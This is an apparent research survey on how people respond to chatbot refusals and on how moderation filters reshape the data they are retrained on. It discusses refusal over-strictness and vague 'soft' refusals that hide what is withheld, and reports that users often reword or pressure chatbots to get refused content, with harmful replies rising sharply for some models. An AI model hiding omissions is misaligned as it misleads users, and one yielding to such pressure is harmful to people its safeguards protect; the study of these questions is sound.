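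The smaller differences are less certain. The bot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, so the drop from 47% to 41% may partly reflect differences between users who give a chatbot their name and those who don't. Empathy lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points compared with plain avoidance and a redirect, but the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 7 points. Li and colleagues report that their best strategy reduced re-offending from 92% to 43%, but nearly all of that reduction came from the redirect.

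The researchers also advise bots never to ask users why they said something offensive. But their bot never changed the subject after asking why, while it always did so after expressing empathy or rebuking the user. Nobody knows how people would have reacted to "Why did you say that?" followed by a question about music.

Li and colleagues worry that changing the subject could teach people that abuse has no consequences, especially when the bot has a female voice. But in their results, a rebuke with a redirect did about as well as avoidance with a redirect, so a bot can object to the abuse and then change the subject.

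All these figures cover only a single conversation, so a user who chatted politely about musicians and came back the next day with more abuse would count as a success.

### What raters prefer

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked which replies to abuse people find appropriate. They sent typical abusive messages to Siri, Alexa and other systems, collected 2,441 replies, and had 472 crowd workers rate them. They asked the raters to call a reply appropriate if it would be acceptable at work.

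Polite refusals ranked first of twelve categories, with an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deliberately changing the subject ranked sixth, and insulting the user back ranked last, with 0.34. The polite refusals included replies like "That is not something I feel compelled to answer," which is close to what the Stanford bot said when it avoided a topic without a redirect. Of the people who heard the Stanford bot's reply, 92% offended again.

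The two findings don't conflict, because a reply can be appropriate and still fail to stop the harassment. The raters were judging somebody else's conversation, and most of them presumably had no wish to harass a chatbot. Cercas Curry and Rieser say that the final measure should come from people using the system. A chatbot trained on the raters' scores would learn to refuse politely, but it couldn't learn from them that it also needed to ask the user about something else.

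### Partial compliance

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which can answer almost anything, so they need a way to handle ambiguous requests. For example, someone who asks how to impersonate a celebrity online may be planning fraud or writing a marketing essay.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested what people think of different refusals. They gave each of 480 participants eight questions, each with a reason for asking. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to turn them into something offensive. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles: full compliance, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, and partial compliance, which gives general information but withholds the harmful detail. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, such as how helpful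 it was, how frustrating it was and whether they would use the chatbot again.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came second, lowering each positive rating by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned motive made little difference on its own, although participants playing a malicious user reacted more negatively to refusals.

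The result partly depends on how the researchers defined partial compliance. The replies were supposed to seem cooperative while staying deliberately vague, and they never said the chatbot was refusing. Participants may have liked them because they didn't notice that anything was missing. Someone who needed the answer for a real task would soon notice, and might ask again or give up on the chatbot. The study can't show which, because every exchange ended after one reply. Participants who were told to imagine a malicious motive also had no reason to keep trying.

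Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its replies in place of a human judge. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score the five styles. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals, while several of the models gave a flat refusal the top score when the motive was malicious. These scores may partly explain why none of the nine chatbots they tested used partial compliance much.

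OpenAI moved toward something similar in 2025 with "safe completions". Its earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The newer method focuses on the safety of the reply, so the model can leave out harmful details and still help with what *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the user's underlying need. OpenAI's evaluation graded the replies for safety and helpfulness but did not track whether users accepted the safer answer or pressed for the missing part.

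*You Shouldn't Have Asked* also examines how 16 recent models respond to 200 harmful requests. Only 4% of the replies supplied part of what the user had asked for. Most refusals were explicit and gave an ethical reason, and many also offered a safer alternative. The paper suggests that moralizing may shame or provoke users, which is plausible, but it measured only the wording of the replies.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

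Interviews can reveal reactions that ratings miss. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about refusals in mental health conversations. Much of this evidence comes from therapists and other professionals commenting on other people's experiences. Only 32 of the survey respondents had used chatbots for support, and 13 of those had encountered a refusal. Six of the 16 interviewees were users.

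Users' reactions ranged from accepting the refusal to abandoning the chatbot. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help, but he later decided that the response had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, which made the advice easier to follow. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, yet still felt that nobody could help. A third switched to Google's Gemini.

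Such accounts show that a reaction exists but not how common it is. They also show that looking only at a user's next message can miss how the user reacted. The man who changed his mind would look like an angry user in a log, and the person who went to Gemini would look in ChatGPT's log like someone who had stopped typing.

One interviewee also gave a reason to doubt the high ratings for partial compliance. She said that "soft" refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere without saying so, seem gentler to new users. With experience, she recognized their standard phrases and found soft refusals worse than flat ones, because they made it hard to tell when the chatbot was withholding something. If many people come to share her view over months of use, a study that asks for a rating after one reply will overestimate how well partial compliance works.

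### When the user follows a script

An easier way to study a conversation beyond the first reply is to write the user's messages in advance. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Useless but Safe?* to test whether chatbots become more helpful when users explain their harmless purpose.

They began with 398 requests that sound harmful, each paired with an innocent reason for asking, and ran 5,970 conversations with each of 14 models' replies under study. In some conversations the simulated user explained their purpose, while in others they only objected, rephrased the request or said things like "I see, okay." For each request, the researchers had a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that the user needed. The score for a conversation is

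$$U = \frac{\text{items covered by at least one reply}}{\text{all items on the checklist}}$$

GPT-5.4, for example, covered 31% of the items in its first reply. Coverage rose to 65% in conversations where the user explained their purpose, but only to 43% where they didn't. Explaining the purpose raised the next reply's score by 16 percentage points relative to the model's average, while objecting to the refusal lowered it by 7 points.

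For 13 of the 14 models, conversations with an explanation also beat a single prompt that gave the reason at the start. The researchers take this as evidence that building up context works better than explaining everything at once. But $U$ can only rise as a conversation gets longer, and several replies have more room for 18 items than one does, so comparing conversations with and without an explanation is fairer.

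The harm score has the same problem, because it uses the worst reply in each conversation. Still, the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose only from 8% to 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The users' purposes in these conversations were innocent by design. A real chatbot can't check a user's purpose, and someone with a worse one could give the same explanation.

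The benchmark can't measure how many people explain themselves after a refusal, because the researchers chose how often each kind of follow-up occurred. If most people give up after the first refusal, a chatbot that recovers very well on the third message will help few of them.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, in which the user refuses. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each began with the user disclosing suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended a crisis line, a clinician or another person, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

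All the chatbots recommended outside help, almost always in their first reply. After that they diverged. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash carried on through an average of 9.94 refusals out of 10. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. (Newer models aren't more yielding in general. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested sixty models with users who pushed them, and the newer ones held their position more often.)

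How often a chatbot repeats its advice to seek help is, by itself, a poor measure of care. The Claude models rarely repeated the advice, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in fewer than 1% of its replies after the subject changed. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

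This is useful information about chatbots, but not about how people react to them. The scripted user declined in the same words every time, whether the chatbot was kind or robotic, and never closed the app. A chatbot could therefore score a perfect 10 even if it were so repetitive that most people would leave after its second recommendation. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be, or which kind of reply leads more people to seek help.

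Using a language model to write the user's messages doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The simulated users in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) have personalities and respond to what the chatbot has said, but their emotions follow a timetable. At turn $t$ of a conversation with $T$ turns, the program calculates

$$\phi_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

and looks up the user's attitude. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the user expresses blame or frustration. Between 0.6 and 0.8, they challenge the chatbot directly. In a ten-turn conversation, the challenge therefore comes at turns 6 and 7 however well the chatbot has handled the first five. Deng and colleagues built this as a stress test and say that it isn't meant to replicate real users in full. The escalation is part of the test's input, so it can't also be evidence that chatbots make people escalate.

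### What chat logs show about leaving and retrying

Chatbot replies are partly random, so the same model may refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on another. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this variation as a natural experiment to test whether people who got a refusal in the first reply were less likely to send another message. The study covers 15 models and uses real conversations from 2023 to mid-2025 in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

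Comparing how often users continue after a refusal and after an answer is badly confounded, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the chatbot replies. For Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Among similar requests, the gap was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Sometimes the comparison can be almost exact. One request for an invented episode of a cartoon series appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. Few requests repeat like this, so Kireyev also used a statistical model to predict, from the text of the request and a risk score, how likely each user was to continue if they got an answer. The estimated effect of a refusal is

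$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}} (Y_i - \hat m_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{answered}} \frac{\hat e_i}{1-\hat e_i}\,(Y_i - \hat m_i)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of refusals, $Y_i$ is 1 if the user continued and 0 if not, $\hat m_i$ is the predicted chance of continuing after an answer, and $\hat e_i$ is the estimated propensity to refuse. For one of the nine refusals of the cartoon request, the predicted chance was 29%. The user left, so that conversation contributes −0.29 to the first sum.

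The second sum corrects the predictions. If people who got answers also left more often than predicted, the estimated effect of refusals on leaving is smaller. Answered requests that the chatbot would usually have refused get more weight because they more closely resemble the refused ones. A request with a propensity of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with a propensity of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.11.

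Kireyev had enough data to estimate the effect of a refusal for 13 combinations of model and collection. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4, though the range of plausible values is wide, from 6.5 to 28 points. The effect also depends on the users. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o lowered the chance of continuing by 7.6 points in a sample of ordinary WildChat traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky requests.

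Most people who kept chatting after a refusal still wanted what the chatbot had refused. A language model classified 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and a further 20% tried to pressure or trick the chatbot into complying, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people would have continued after an answer, and a refusal reduces that to 27. About 21 of those 27 would still be seeking what the chatbot had refused, so a company that counted all 27 as satisfied customers would greatly overestimate satisfaction.

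The people who stopped typing are harder to interpret. In the three largest WildChat samples, about four in five closely matched pairs of requests came from the same internet address, so the same people were apparently sending nearly the same request in separate conversations. In one pair, a user sent identical text twice, dropped the conversation where the chatbot refused, and continued the one where it answered. Kireyev's measure counts the dropped conversation as disengagement, even though the user hadn't given up on the request.

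Some of the measured drop may therefore come from people who opened a new chat and tried again. Kireyev repeated the matching with pairs from different users and found drops at least as large, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a refused user's next conversation still doesn't count as continuing. The WildChat records include dates and scrambled internet addresses, so researchers could look for the same request in the user's later conversations.

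Kireyev also assumes that chance determines which of several similar requests the chatbot refuses. But a detail missing from the statistical model could affect both the refusal and the user's patience. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few similar answered requests for a precise estimate, so Kireyev left it out of the main results.

Some evidence suggests that the form of a refusal matters. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the chance of another message was 16.6 points lower after short refusals and 9.6 points lower after long ones. This fits with the higher ratings given to refusals that offer an explanation or some information. But the chatbot may also have given short refusals to different kinds of requests, which could explain some of the difference.

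Researchers have not yet isolated partial compliance in chat logs, because it is hard to separate from refusal. The two classifiers that labeled the replies agreed 89% of the time overall, but in the ordinary traffic for GPT-4o mini, the second gave a different label to 82% of the replies the first had labeled refusals. Kireyev suggests that this model often gave soft refusals, which are the kind of reply that needs studying.

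Complaints can't replace tracking what people do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the same two collections and found that people mostly gave feedback on poor answers, not on refusals. They also tended to praise the chatbot when it went along with an inappropriate request. A developer who relied on this feedback would hear little from people who left and would get praise from people the chatbot should have refused.

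### Testing how to refuse

No company seems to have published a randomized trial of what people do after a language-model assistant refuses a request. One reason, Kireyev points out, is that comparing refusals with answers would mean deliberately answering risky requests. Businesses that build on another company's model also usually can't adjust how often it refuses.

But a trial of *how* to refuse avoids the ethical problem, since every group gets a reply without the harmful detail. The Stanford team ran a similar trial of replies to abuse in 2020. Companies also run live tests of other changes to their chatbots. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports one that compared two versions of a chatbot over three weeks, with about 6,700 users each. Seven-day retention was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version,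 although total time spent talking to it didn't change.

A company could randomly assign users to receive a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a vague partial answer, or a partial answer with a note on what was left out. Comparing the last two would show whether people like partial answers only when they don't notice that something is missing. If 27% of users send another message after a flat refusal, about 1,300 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 32%.

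The company would have to read those messages to tell whether a rise came from people repeating the request or from people asking about something else. It would also have to link each user's conversations over a few weeks to find people who made the same request in a new chat. Anyone who took the request to another company's chatbot would still appear to have dropped it, unless the researchers asked them.

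## A moderation filter that changes its own data

Platforms regularly retrain their classifiers because the messages people write drift away from the training data, a change called distribution shift. Retraining on recent messages works well if the shift has an outside cause, such as an election. But if people changed their messages because of the classifier, they may change them again when the platform deploys the retrained version.

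Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described this problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of their examples is fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt to the system in place.

### Stable points and optima

In place of supervised learning's single fixed distribution, Perdomo and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings $\theta$. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

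$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

Here $z$ is a data point and $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how bad the model's errors are. The settings appear twice because changing them changes both the model's decisions and the data. The model with the lowest performative risk is called the performative optimum.

A stable point is a model that is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

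$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

A platform can recognize a stable point by collecting new data, retraining and checking whether the model stays the same. Even at a stable point, a different model might have produced different data and a lower loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model. An optimum is harder to recognize, since data collected under one model generally don't show how people would react to another.

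### A filter with one setting

A small invented filter shows how far apart the two can be. Its strictness $s$ is the share of harmful messages it blocks, from 0 to 1. The volume of harmful messages that people try to post is

$$h(s) = 0.4(1 - a s)$$

where $a$ describes how they react. If $a$ is positive, the filter deters people, and if it is negative, the filter provokes them. The platform's total cost is

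$$h(s)(1 - s) + \frac{s^2}{2}$$

The first term measures the harmful messages that get through. The second is the penalty for blocking harmless speech, which grows faster as the filter gets stricter.

When the platform retrains, it treats the current volume $h$ as fixed. The slope of the loss is then $s - h$, so the loss is lowest when the strictness $s$ equals $h$. Before the platform has a filter, the volume is 0.4, so the first filter it fits has a strictness of 0.4.

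Suppose the filter deters people, with $a = 0.5$. A strictness of 0.4 cuts the volume to 0.32, so the platform relaxes the filter to 0.32. The volume then rises to 0.336, the platform tightens the filter to match, and both settle at 0.333. If the filter provokes people, with $a = -0.5$, strictness rises from 0.4 to 0.48, then to 0.496, and settles at 0.5.

To find the optimum, the platform has to include the reaction in the cost before minimizing it. With $a = 0.5$, the cost is $0.4 - 0.6s + 0.7s^2$, which is lowest at $s = 0.6/1.4$, or 0.429. With $a = -0.5$, it is $0.4 - 0.2s + 0.3s^2$, which is lowest at 0.333.

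| | Filter deters: strictness | Cost | Filter provokes: strictness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.400 | 0.272 | 0.400 | 0.368 |
| After retraining settles | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Optimum | 0.429 | 0.271 | 0.333 | 0.367 |

Retraining makes the filter too lax when it deters people and too strict when it provokes them. In the first case, the platform relaxes the filter because there are fewer harmful messages, even though the filter's strictness was keeping them down. In the second, it responds to the anger it has caused by causing more. Either way, the platform ends up with a higher cost than if it had kept its first fit. (That is true of this filter whenever the starting volume is below 0.5. Above that, some retraining can help.)

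Retraining ends up with total harm only about 2% above the optimum, but the people affected would notice the difference. When the filter deters users, 24% more harmful messages get through after retraining than at the optimum. When it provokes them, the harm from wrongly blocked speech is more than twice as high as at the optimum.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

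$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the data can change when the settings change. For any two models,

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. In the invented filter, raising the strictness by 0.1 changes the volume by 0.02, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

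Strong convexity, $\gamma$, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A strongly convex loss has a single best setting, and the larger $\gamma$ is, the less that setting can move for a given change in the data. The $s^2/2$ term gives the filter's loss a $\gamma$ of 1.

Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. For the filter, $\beta$ is also 1, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

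Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. This bound is 0.2 for the filter, so the filter settles quickly, with the distance shrinking from 0.067 to 0.013 to 0.003.

If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail. Suppose people react much more strongly, with $a = 2.5$, so that $\varepsilon$ is 1. A strictness of 0.4 now stops people from posting any harmful messages. The platform retrains on this data and sets the strictness to 0. The harmful messages return, the next retraining raises the strictness back to 0.4, and the cycle repeats forever without reaching the stable point at 0.2.

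Losing strong convexity can be just as bad, even with a mild reaction. Let $a$ be 0.5 again, but suppose the loss from wrongly blocked speech is $0.35s$ instead of $s^2/2$. The total loss is now linear in $s$ for any fixed volume, so the platform should block everything if the volume is above 0.35 and nothing if it is below. With no filter the volume is 0.4, so the platform blocks everything. That cuts the volume to 0.2, so the platform then blocks nothing, and the volume returns to 0.4.

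The condition can be stricter than necessary, however. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed their financial details to get a better credit score. The simulation used real records of 18,357 people and an invented rule for how they would react. One method adjusted the model by a small step each round instead of refitting it completely. None of the reaction strengths they tried met the theorem's condition for this method, but the model still settled when the reaction was weak.

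Beyond the limit, the problem can become hard for any method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even slightly past the limit, finding an approximate stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear reaction, similar to those of the invented filter. But the difficulty comes from having many settings at once, and a platform with only one could find the stable point by trial and error.

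Even when retraining works, it finds the stable point and not the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most

$$\frac{2 L_z \varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the invented filter, that gives a maximum distance of 0.4, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. The actual distances are 0.095 and 0.167. So the guarantee is useful when people hardly react, and says little when they react as much as they do here.

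### When people react slowly

The invented users react in full before the platform retrains. On a real platform, many people won't come across a new filter for weeks. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one version, a fraction $\delta$ of the data responds to the current model in each round and the rest stays as it was:

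$$d_t = (1 - \delta)\, d_{t-1} + \delta\, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$$

Suppose the filter deters people, with $a = 0.5$, but only a quarter of the reaction occurs each round. The first fit is still 0.4. The volume falls only to 0.38, so the platform relaxes the filter to 0.38, then to 0.366 and 0.356. The filter reaches the same stable point of 0.333, but it takes 12 rounds of retraining to get within 0.001, compared with 3 before.

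A slow reaction is also easy to underestimate. If the platform kept the strictness at 0.4, the volume would eventually fall by 0.08, but it would fall by only 0.02 in the first round. A one-round trial would therefore miss three quarters of the effect.

Slowness can even help. With the extreme reaction of $a = 2.5$, the strictness no longer swings between 0.4 and 0. It goes from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.25 and settles at 0.2, because the platform never sees a sudden change. But memory doesn't always have a calming effect. Brown and colleagues give an example in which old data and the new reaction add together, and retraining fails even though it would have converged without memory. Their general condition is therefore stricter:

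$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

In this version, $\varepsilon$ also limits how strongly the new data depend on the old. The slow filter violates the condition because three quarters of its data carry over each round, but it still settles.

A platform can also wait until people have finished reacting before it retrains. Brown and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three groups of loan applicants. One group reacted to the current model, another to the previous one, and the third to the one before that. Waiting usually meant fewer rounds of retraining but took longer overall. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2% more favorable predictions than the slowest, whether or not the lender waited. On a moderated platform, the fast group might be regulars who tell each other what the filter blocks, and the slow group might be newcomers who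 find out when their posts are removed.

Some reactions, such as a user's response to a third warning, depend on more than the last round. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes a more general setting, in which the data can depend on the whole history of deployed models.

### When people try to beat the filter

Perdomo and colleagues limit the size of the overall reaction without explaining why anyone reacts. An older approach, strategic classification, starts from what each person wants. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who can change their input before the Jury classifies it. The Contestant's utility rises by 1 if they are accepted and falls by 1 if they are rejected. Changing the input also lowers their utility, so they will turn a rejection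 into an acceptance if the change lowers it by less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people according to their original input.

Suppose the Jury wants to accept everyone with a score above 5, and each extra point costs the Contestant 1. If the Jury sets the threshold at 5, people who started just above 3 will raise their scores and get in. If it sets the threshold at 7, reaching it will be worthwhile only for people who started above 5. The Jury then accepts the right people, but those who started between 5 and 7 have to raise their scores even though they already deserved to pass. A stricter moderation filter can similarly force people to reword innocent messages to avoid being blocked.

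Raising the threshold doesn't help if users can make the change without effort. Writing "1d10t" takes almost none, and readers still understand it. Hardt and colleagues give more weight to features that are hard to fake. They tested this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can easily make a review longer, but removing a link or phone number may defeat its purpose. The resulting classifier beat a standard one even with a small amount of gaming, and even when the researchers' assumptions about the difficulty of each change were partly wrong. However, they calculated spammers' reactions rather than observing them. They also proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally hard when the difficulty of changing features can follow any pattern.

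Strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction, describes evasion well because users who disguise an insult are still posting an insult. It is less useful for describing users who apologize, get angry or leave, because the filter has then changed what they want to say, or whether they say anything, and not just how they spell it.

### Learning the reaction from recorded predictions

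If the platform knew how people would react, it could calculate the optimum directly. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when it can learn this from its own records. They want to know the expected outcome for a person with features $x$ if the model's prediction were set to $\hat{y}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x,\ \text{do}(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})]$$

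The "do" means that somebody sets the prediction, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. In moderation, $x$ could describe a message and its author, $\hat{y}$ could be the classifier's score, and $Y$ could be whether the author breaks a rule in the following week.

A model trained without the recorded predictions will mispredict outcomes when the platform changes its classifier. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed this for a simple case where the prediction adds $\alpha\hat{y}$ to the outcome. The extra error is proportional to $\alpha^2$ and to the average squared difference between the old and new classifiers' predictions.

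Recording the predictions is necessary but may not be enough. If the classifier always gives the same message by the same author the same score, the effect of the score is impossible to separate from the effect of the message. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the two can come apart:

- The platform adds some randomness to its predictions, so that similar cases get different scores.
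- The classifier is more complicated than the true relationship between messages and outcomes, so its quirks give different scores to cases that should otherwise turn out alike.
- The predictions are discrete, such as "delete" or "keep", while the outcome would otherwise change gradually with the features, as in the comparison at Facebook's deletion threshold.

The method assumes that predictions change outcomes but not features. A platform could therefore use it to learn whether a warned user breaks another rule, but not how users will spell their next insult, because the spelling is one of the features. The method also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, but deleting a comment on Facebook seems to have changed how other people behaved in the same thread.

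### Smooth crowds and persistent evaders

The convergence theorem requires similar models to produce similar data. A group of users can meet this condition even if each person's behavior changes suddenly. Suppose each of 1,000 users stops posting insults at a different level of filter strictness, with the levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising the strictness from 0.40 to 0.41 then changes the behavior of only ten people.

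People who probe the filter and share what they learn behave very differently. If the same 1,000 users read a forum post about which spellings still get past the filter, a tiny change in the filter could make all of them switch at once. The sensitivity would then be so high that the theorem would guarantee nothing. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the data flip as soon as a setting crosses one half, so no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

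A filter could get into a similar loop with two spellings of an insult. The platform blocks one, so users switch to the other. The platform then retrains the filter only on recent messages, so the filter blocks the new spelling but stops blocking the old one, and users switch back. Keeping older examples in the training data would break this loop, though users can still invent a third spelling, as many did on Instagram.

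The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) also distinguishes performative prediction, which assumes a smooth reaction, from strategic classification, which models what each person is trying to achieve. A platform probably needs both, since only a few of its users are studying the filter.

The theorem is also hard to apply to modern classifiers, which are usually neural networks, because a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its internal settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that users react to a model's predictions instead of those settings. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), this makes the convexity requirement much easier for neural networks to meet. The assumption is also more realistic, because users see which posts disappear, not the numbers inside the classifier.

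### How strong is the reaction?

All of these results depend on the sensitivity, which researchers have rarely measured. Brown and colleagues admit that there is "no clear way to verify in practice" that a fixed pattern of reaction exists, let alone how sensitive it is. Kehrenberg and colleagues write in their survey of the field that they know of no work that has mapped $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ by deploying a series of models and recording the data each one produced. Such a project would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical, and its results would cover only the models tried. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add an invented reaction, as in the credit simulation.

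None of the moderation studies estimated a sensitivity either, but some offer clues. Hiding comments on Facebook had no measurable effect on commenters' later violations. If people don't react to moderation, the first fit, the stable point and the optimum are the same, and ordinary retraining is fine. Deleting comments did change what commenters did next, but an estimate at one threshold can't show how the total volume of harmful comments changes when Facebook moves the threshold.

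Twitter's prompt allows a very rough estimate of $a$. About 17% of prompts led users to send a milder reply or none, and people in the prompt group wrote about 6% fewer replies that qualified for a prompt. If the prompt counts as a filter with a strictness of 0.17, then $a$ is about 0.06/0.17, or 0.35. With that value, retraining the invented filter would settle at 0.35, compared with an optimum of 0.42, and the total cost would be about 1% higher than necessary. This assumes that people react to being blocked as they do to a prompt, and that the reaction grows linearly. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the excess cost on a real platform could be much more than 1%, or zero.

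A platform could do much better by trying several levels of strictness on purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method where the platform deploys a range of models, uses the results to estimate how users react, and then calculates the optimum. For the invented filter, two settings would be enough to find the optimum of 0.429. The volume is 0.36 at a strictness of 0.2 and 0.28 at 0.6, which tells the platform that each increase of 0.1 in strictness lowers the volume by 0.02.

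The platform could calculate the same slope from its retraining history, since the volume of harmful messages rose from 0.32 to 0.336 when the platform relaxed the filter from 0.4 to 0.32. Ordinary retraining does not use this history because it relies only on the latest data. In practice, the volume also changes with the news and the season, so a randomized trial of different settings would be more reliable.

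Even a good estimate of the volume could lead the platform to the wrong policy. Users who left and users who evaded the filter undetected would both look deterred in the formula, so the platform would conclude that it should make the filter stricter.

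## Choosing for the moment or planning ahead

A retrained filter responds to what many users did last month. A similar problem arises whenever a system chooses an intervention for one person, because that person may come back.

In an invented example, a chatbot receives a harmful request and can either refuse bluntly or redirect the user to a safer topic. The refusal scores 1.0. The redirect scores 0.8, because it sometimes reveals a little of what the user asked for. But half of the refused users come back and get through by rewording the request, which subtracts 2 from the score, while only a tenth of the redirected users do.

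| | Score now | Users who return | Score including the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 |
| Redirect | 0.8 | 10% | 0.8 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 |

A contextual bandit refuses because refusing scores 1.0 and redirecting scores 0.8. It also receives the reworded requests and records their penalty, but it treats them as new cases unrelated to the refusals. Sequential training counts what follows each choice, so it scores refusing at 0 and redirecting at 0.6, and redirects.

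The two methods sometimes make the same choice. If the penalty for a successful rewording were only 0.4, refusing would score 0.8 and redirecting 0.76, so the bandit would be right to refuse. Redirecting becomes the better choice when the penalty exceeds 0.5.

Some proposals for moderation ignore how a decision affects later posts. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) treats hate speech moderation as a bandit problem, with a reward of 1 for publishing a harmless post, -0.5 for publishing a hateful one and 0.5 for blocking any post. The reward doesn't depend on what the user posts next. A system can also use reinforcement learning without planning ahead. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train more accurate classifiers.

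### Testing a new policy on old logs

A company can estimate how a new policy would do before trying it on anyone, provided that its log includes propensities. It gives each logged case a weight, which is the new policy's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the old policy's probability:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the message, $a_i$ the action, $p_i$ its propensity, $r_i$ the score that followed and $\pi$ the new policy.

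Suppose the log holds 1,000 conversations in which the old policy refused 80% of the time and redirected 20% of the time. The company wants to swap those percentages. Each logged refusal gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each redirect gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. With the immediate scores, the estimate for the new policy is

$$\frac{800 \times 0.25 \times 1.0 + 200 \times 4 \times 0.8}{1{,}000} = 0.84$$

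The old policy averaged 0.96, so the new one looks worse. If the log also records who came back, the company can use the scores of 0 and 0.6 instead. The new policy then gets 0.48 and the old one 0.12. Both calculations use the same log and weights, so the company can find the problem with refusals from a fixed log, as long as somebody recorded what happened next.

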